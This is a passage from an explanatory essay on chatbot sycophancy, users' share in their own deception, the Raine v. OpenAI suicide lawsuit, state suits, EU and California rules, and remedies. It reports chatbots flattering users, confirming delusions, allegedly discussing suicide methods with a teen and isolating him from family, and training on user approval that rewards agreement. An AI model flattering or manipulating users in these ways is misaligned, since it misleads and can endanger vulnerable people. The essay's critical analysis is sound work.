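Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, although those who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the ordinary one. The study split 200 people between four versions for the policy discussions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a few minutes with a more flattering chatbot will reliably entrench someone's views.

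### Is a careful reasoner in the loop deceiving themselves?

Chandra and colleagues argue that we should not blame delusional spirals on lazy or irrational thinking, since a perfect reasoner can fall into one. This seems right for the uninformed user, who supplies a harmless guess and assumes that the chatbot would have answered differently if the guess had been wrong. Abbott's guests made the same kind of assumption when they took the ball on the shelf for the one that had floated. The assumption is false, but people can make it without carelessness or wishful thinking, so this is not self-deception in the motivated sense.

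The preference for agreeable chatbots could mean that motive plays a part in the deception after all, because people who choose a source for its agreement are partly responsible for the answers they get. But many of those who chose the sycophantic chatbot did so because they felt understood, and it isn't irrational to prefer a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to. They go wrong only if they later treat its agreement as evidence. And someone who sincerely calls the chatbot objective doesn't know that they have chosen a sycophantic one.

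The clearest case of self-deception would be a user who knows that the chatbot would agree with almost anything but still takes its agreement as support. Researchers could look for such users by asking people, before they read a reply, how likely the chatbot would be to agree with them if they were wrong. Suppose someone who is 50 per cent sure of an idea answers "90 per cent". Even if the chatbot were certain to agree with a correct idea, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and should raise their confidence to no more than 53 per cent. If they say they are 80 per cent sure after reading the reply, a mistaken view of the chatbot can't explain the whole increase, because their own estimate implied that its agreement was almost no evidence.

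## Who is responsible, and what protects people?

Someone who counts a chatbot's automatic agreement as support has contributed to their own mistake, but this doesn't settle who is to blame. People contribute causally to a result if it would have been different without what they did. Abbott's decoy would have had no effect if his guests had stayed in their chairs, so they contributed to the deception by getting up. Blame also depends on what people knew, what they had agreed to, and how easily they could have prevented the harm.

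Suppose a man telephones a woman, pretends to work for her bank, and persuades her to move £5,000 to a "safe" account. She would still have the money if he had not called or if she had refused to transfer it. Because the theft needed both of them, it makes little sense to say that he caused 70 per cent of it and she caused 30. Blame is much easier to assign, because he lied in order to steal, while she believed a plausible caller. If she ignored a warning from the bank, she was careless, but that does not reduce his guilt.

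A magic audience may contribute more than she did, since spectators shuffle the cards, follow instructions and avoid spoiling the trick. Nobody is to blame, because the spectators agreed to the deception and lose nothing from it.

Responsibility is harder to assign with chatbots. The user chose to open the program and usually knows that it is software, but someone who agrees to talk to a friendly machine has not agreed to take bad medical advice from it. There may also be no fraudster, because the developers may only have wanted to make a pleasant product. Companies can still be responsible for harm they did not intend, just as a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps selling ladders it knows crack, even though its customers choose to climb them.

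### Does admitting a share give users control?

*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) builds on Natale's idea of banal deception to argue that chatbots and their users produce deception together. Training makes a chatbot agreeable and easy to use, and users supply the rest from their own social expectations. They keep the humanlike performance going by responding as they would to a person.

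Narwane and colleagues acknowledge that calling users complicit may seem harsh, but they do so for a practical reason. A user is one half of the conversation, so a user who recognises their own part can change it or withdraw. They suggest education and tools to help users do this, but only as ideas for discussion, and they do not test any of them.

They also connect shared production with the philosopher Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", in which a learning system behaves in ways its makers did not foresee, so the usual rules of liability don't clearly apply. They propose researching models of "distributed responsibility" to fill the gap. But shared production doesn't by itself create a gap, since the fraudster and the woman also produced the transfer together and we still know whom to blame.

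The main objection to saying that audiences contribute to their own deception is that it shifts blame onto victims. Chatbot users see only their own conversations, while the company can study millions of them and change the program for everyone. Telling users that they are partly in control may therefore exaggerate what they can do. Someone in the middle of a delusion also has trouble noticing that they are helping to maintain it.

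The objection is strongest for children, and Narwane and colleagues accept that children are less able to resist and to control their actions. Yet they discuss a 16-year-old's death as a case in which a user might become an active participant in his own deception, and they describe the chatbot as simply reflecting his downward spiral back to him. This may understate the chatbot's role, since the chatbots in Mehta and colleagues' logs also reinforced their own delusional messages.

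Shared production also doesn't account for harm to people who never used the chatbot. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. His mother had no part in his conversations with the chatbot, whatever he contributed to them.

The argument about control seems right as advice but wrong as a way to assign blame. A cyclist can reduce the risk of an accident by wearing bright clothes, but a driver who runs a red light is still at fault even if the cyclist wore black.

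### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that he first asked ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts and gave him information about suicide methods.

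His parents attribute this to "deliberate design choices": a memory that stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, greater sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They also allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him he let his brother see. If the quotation is representative, the chatbot was adding something he had not said. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

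OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described by Carrier Management (2025), its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The filing, quoted by Futurism, attributes the harm, to the extent that it had any cause, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also cited its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".

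Even if the figure of 100 is accurate, it may not decide the case. His parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave perfunctory details of crisis services and then continued to discuss methods, so both sides could be right about the referrals. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the parents quoted selected parts of the chats. It says it gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the whole record will be better evidence than either side's selection.

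One weakness of the misuse argument is that, in California, a manufacturer generally remains liable for misuse it could have foreseen. A company that prohibits using its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that use. A court can still reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's fault, so someone with losses of $100,000 who was 20 per cent at fault would receive $80,000. When the injured person is a child, the law judges fault by the standard of a careful child of the same age, not that of an adult who might be expected to read the terms of use.

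California's courts have since brought many similar cases together in one proceeding, and the request to combine them covered the Raines' case. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. The judge was still planning how to proceed at the time.

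### The states sue

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Moore and colleagues' study of 19 harmed users. Some states went to court in 2026, beginning with Florida on 1 June (Fortune, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October.

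The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying no system is perfect and pointing to its protections for teenagers.

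Two more states sued OpenAI in November. California accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the state considers the safeguards in the new "ChatGPT for Teens" easy to bypass. Oregon also alleges that this version didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No particular incident in Oregon led to the suit.

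The argument about misuse is a poor answer to the claims about safety. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe and knew that it was not, it deceived them with an ordinary false statement. The parents contributed only their trust, and what a child later typed would not make the statement true. These are still allegations, and the states will have to show what OpenAI claimed and knew.

### What European law forbids

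Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

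The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour, even if nobody intended this. This matters for sycophancy, which developers may produce by accident. But it is debatable whether flattery that a model learned in training is "purposefully manipulative", and most flattery does no significant harm. A chatbot that praises a dull poem is almost certainly legal, but there is a much stronger case for applying the ban to one that encourages a delusional user to stop taking medication.

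Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Such notices mainly help people who don't already know.

A more specific California law for companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The rule became law before anyone had good evidence that repeated reminders work.

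### What users can do

Different protections address different ways people contribute to their own deception. Some have worked in experiments with people, but often in settings quite unlike a long conversation with a chatbot.

| What the person supplies | Possible protection | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of an impressive result | Learning the method | People watching a fake psychic |
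| An assumption that the source is neutral | A warning or label | People reading AI-written messages or writing with AI |
| A one-sided search term | Broader terms or results | People using search engines and chatbots |
| A stated belief | Asking a question instead | Chatbots only |
| A biased reading of the evidence | Considering the opposite | People reading research summaries |
| Quick acceptance of an answer | Added friction | People using an AI decision aid |
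| Confidence that they can't be fooled | A harmless experience of being fooled | People judging advertisements |

The experiments with fake psychics and AI-written messages suggested that there is better evidence for teaching people how a deception works than for giving them a general warning or label. To warn users about sycophancy, it might help to tell them that the chatbot tends to support whichever view they state first.

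In 21 experiments published in 2025, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky found that people's existing beliefs influence the terms they search for. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful may search for its risks, and someone who enjoys coffee may search for its benefits. Search engines and chatbots answer these one-sided questions as asked, so even without flattery or lies, each person gets results that leave their belief much as it was.

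Leung and Urminsky found that people changed their beliefs more when the search engine or chatbot was changed to give broader results whatever they typed. Users can choose broader terms themselves, such as "caffeine health effects", but prompting them to correct for their narrow searches helped only a little. This supports Narwane and colleagues' view that users contribute to the problem, but it suggests that the system's designers are in a better position to fix it.

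Asking a question instead of making a statement may also prevent some sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell*, a 2026 paper by Magda Dubois and colleagues, compared chatbots' replies to questions and to statements with the same content. The chatbots were considerably more sycophantic in response to statements, and their sycophancy increased with how certain the user sounded. Telling a model to turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

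This experiment measured replies, so it doesn't show that people who ask questions end up with more accurate beliefs. The wording also matters, because a question like "Could the new lights at work be giving me headaches?" still reveals the user's guess. Asking "What commonly causes headaches at work?" avoids this, though the user then has to read about causes they may not care about.

If the guess is already in the conversation, the user can still consider the opposite. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People told to be as fair as possible still thought better of the study that agreed with them, and their views became more extreme. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, which largely removed the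 bias.

Chatbot users could ask themselves, "Would I find this argument convincing if it supported the other side?" This question seems more useful than the instruction to "be objective" because it gives people something definite to do. But it can't supply facts the chatbot left out. To find those, users have to put the opposite view to the chatbot in a new conversation or look elsewhere.

*Friction* is anything that slows down an easy action. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in 2021 with 199 people who could get advice from a simulated AI on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but they still followed it too often. The designs that helped them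 most tended to be the ones they liked least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

OPB notes that OpenAI lists break reminders among its existing safeguards. These reminders add friction by interrupting the conversation, whereas Buçinca and colleagues added it by making people think about a particular decision. An interruption gives users no reason to doubt what the chatbot has said, so a lonely user may come back from a break with the same belief.

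Being fooled once may also make people more careful. In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to recognise advertisements in which a supposed authority had no relevant expertise. The lesson worked best when the researchers first showed students that they had fallen for such an advertisement themselves. Telling them they were vulnerable was less effective, perhaps because people tend to assume that only others are.

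Forer's classroom trick gave his students a similar experience. A chatbot could do the same by letting new users argue one side of a question, then the other, and showing them that it had praised both. Nobody seems to have tested this. The exercise might also make people distrust good answers, so researchers should measure whether users become better at telling sound support from empty support, not only whether they become more suspicious.

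### What developers can change

Developers can try to remove sycophancy in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models extra training examples in which a user's stated opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. The models then became less likely to repeat users' opinions, which should make their agreement more informative.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Since users tend to prefer agreement, a developer that trains a model on their approval may teach it to agree.

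A second option is to make chatbots seem less human. Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 2,165 people, who read or heard answers from a simulated chatbot. People who also heard a voice considered the information more accurate than those who only read it. Replacing "I" with "the system" made a difference on only one of the topics. So removing the voice would probably reduce trust somewhat, but in correct answers as well as wrong ones.

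Warmth may make chatbots less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found in 2025 that training several language models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. This is a stronger reason for caution than the effect of a voice, because it concerns whether the answers are right. Developers might still be able to train for both warmth and accuracy.

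Chatbots can also give users evidence that could prove them wrong, as random examples did in Batista and Griffiths's number task. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that such evidence can weaken beliefs people care about. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and had not recovered two months later.

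These people told the chatbot exactly what they believed and why. A sycophantic chatbot would have used that information to agree with them, but this one used it to find relevant objections. The result depended on the researchers' instruction to argue against the theory, and a chatbot with other instructions could use the same information to mislead people. Users would also need to tolerate the disagreement, and Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the version of a chatbot that put accuracy first.

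Testing whether such changes last requires long conversations. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations, and suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. Talking about sentience may also keep people in the conversation longer. Narwane and colleagues propose audits that follow conversations over time instead of examining isolated screens. These audits would at least show regulators whether a chatbot that passes a test on its first reply behaves the same way later in the conversation.

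### The companies' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against manipulation and flattery. In the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, flatter people, or encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Anthropic also suggests a test for manipulation, which is that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. A magician's method would fail this test, but the audience consents to the magician keeping it secret.

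OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. The facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. The models also should not steer users towards an agenda of their own. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and the omission of relevant facts as steering, so this rule covers a chatbot that misleads people using only true statements.

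These are statements of what the companies want, and measurements from 2026 suggest that models don't always comply. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed users' actions more often than people did, and in Naveed and Fain's tests OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users noticeably less when told to put accuracy first. That extra instruction would probably have made less difference if the model had already been fully following the rule against sycophancy. But neither study was designed to check compliance, and some of the agreement may have been on matters of opinion where a chatbot could reasonably take either side.

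OpenAI's rule about phrasing would be easy to test. Researchers could ask a model 100 factual questions three times each, once neutrally, once with the user favouring the right answer and once with the user favouring a wrong one. If the model's answers to 12 of the questions differed across the three versions, it would have broken the rule on those 12, except where answers vary by chance even when the wording stays the same. Anthropic's test is harder to check from outside because it depends on how the model would describe its own influence, and that description might not be accurate.
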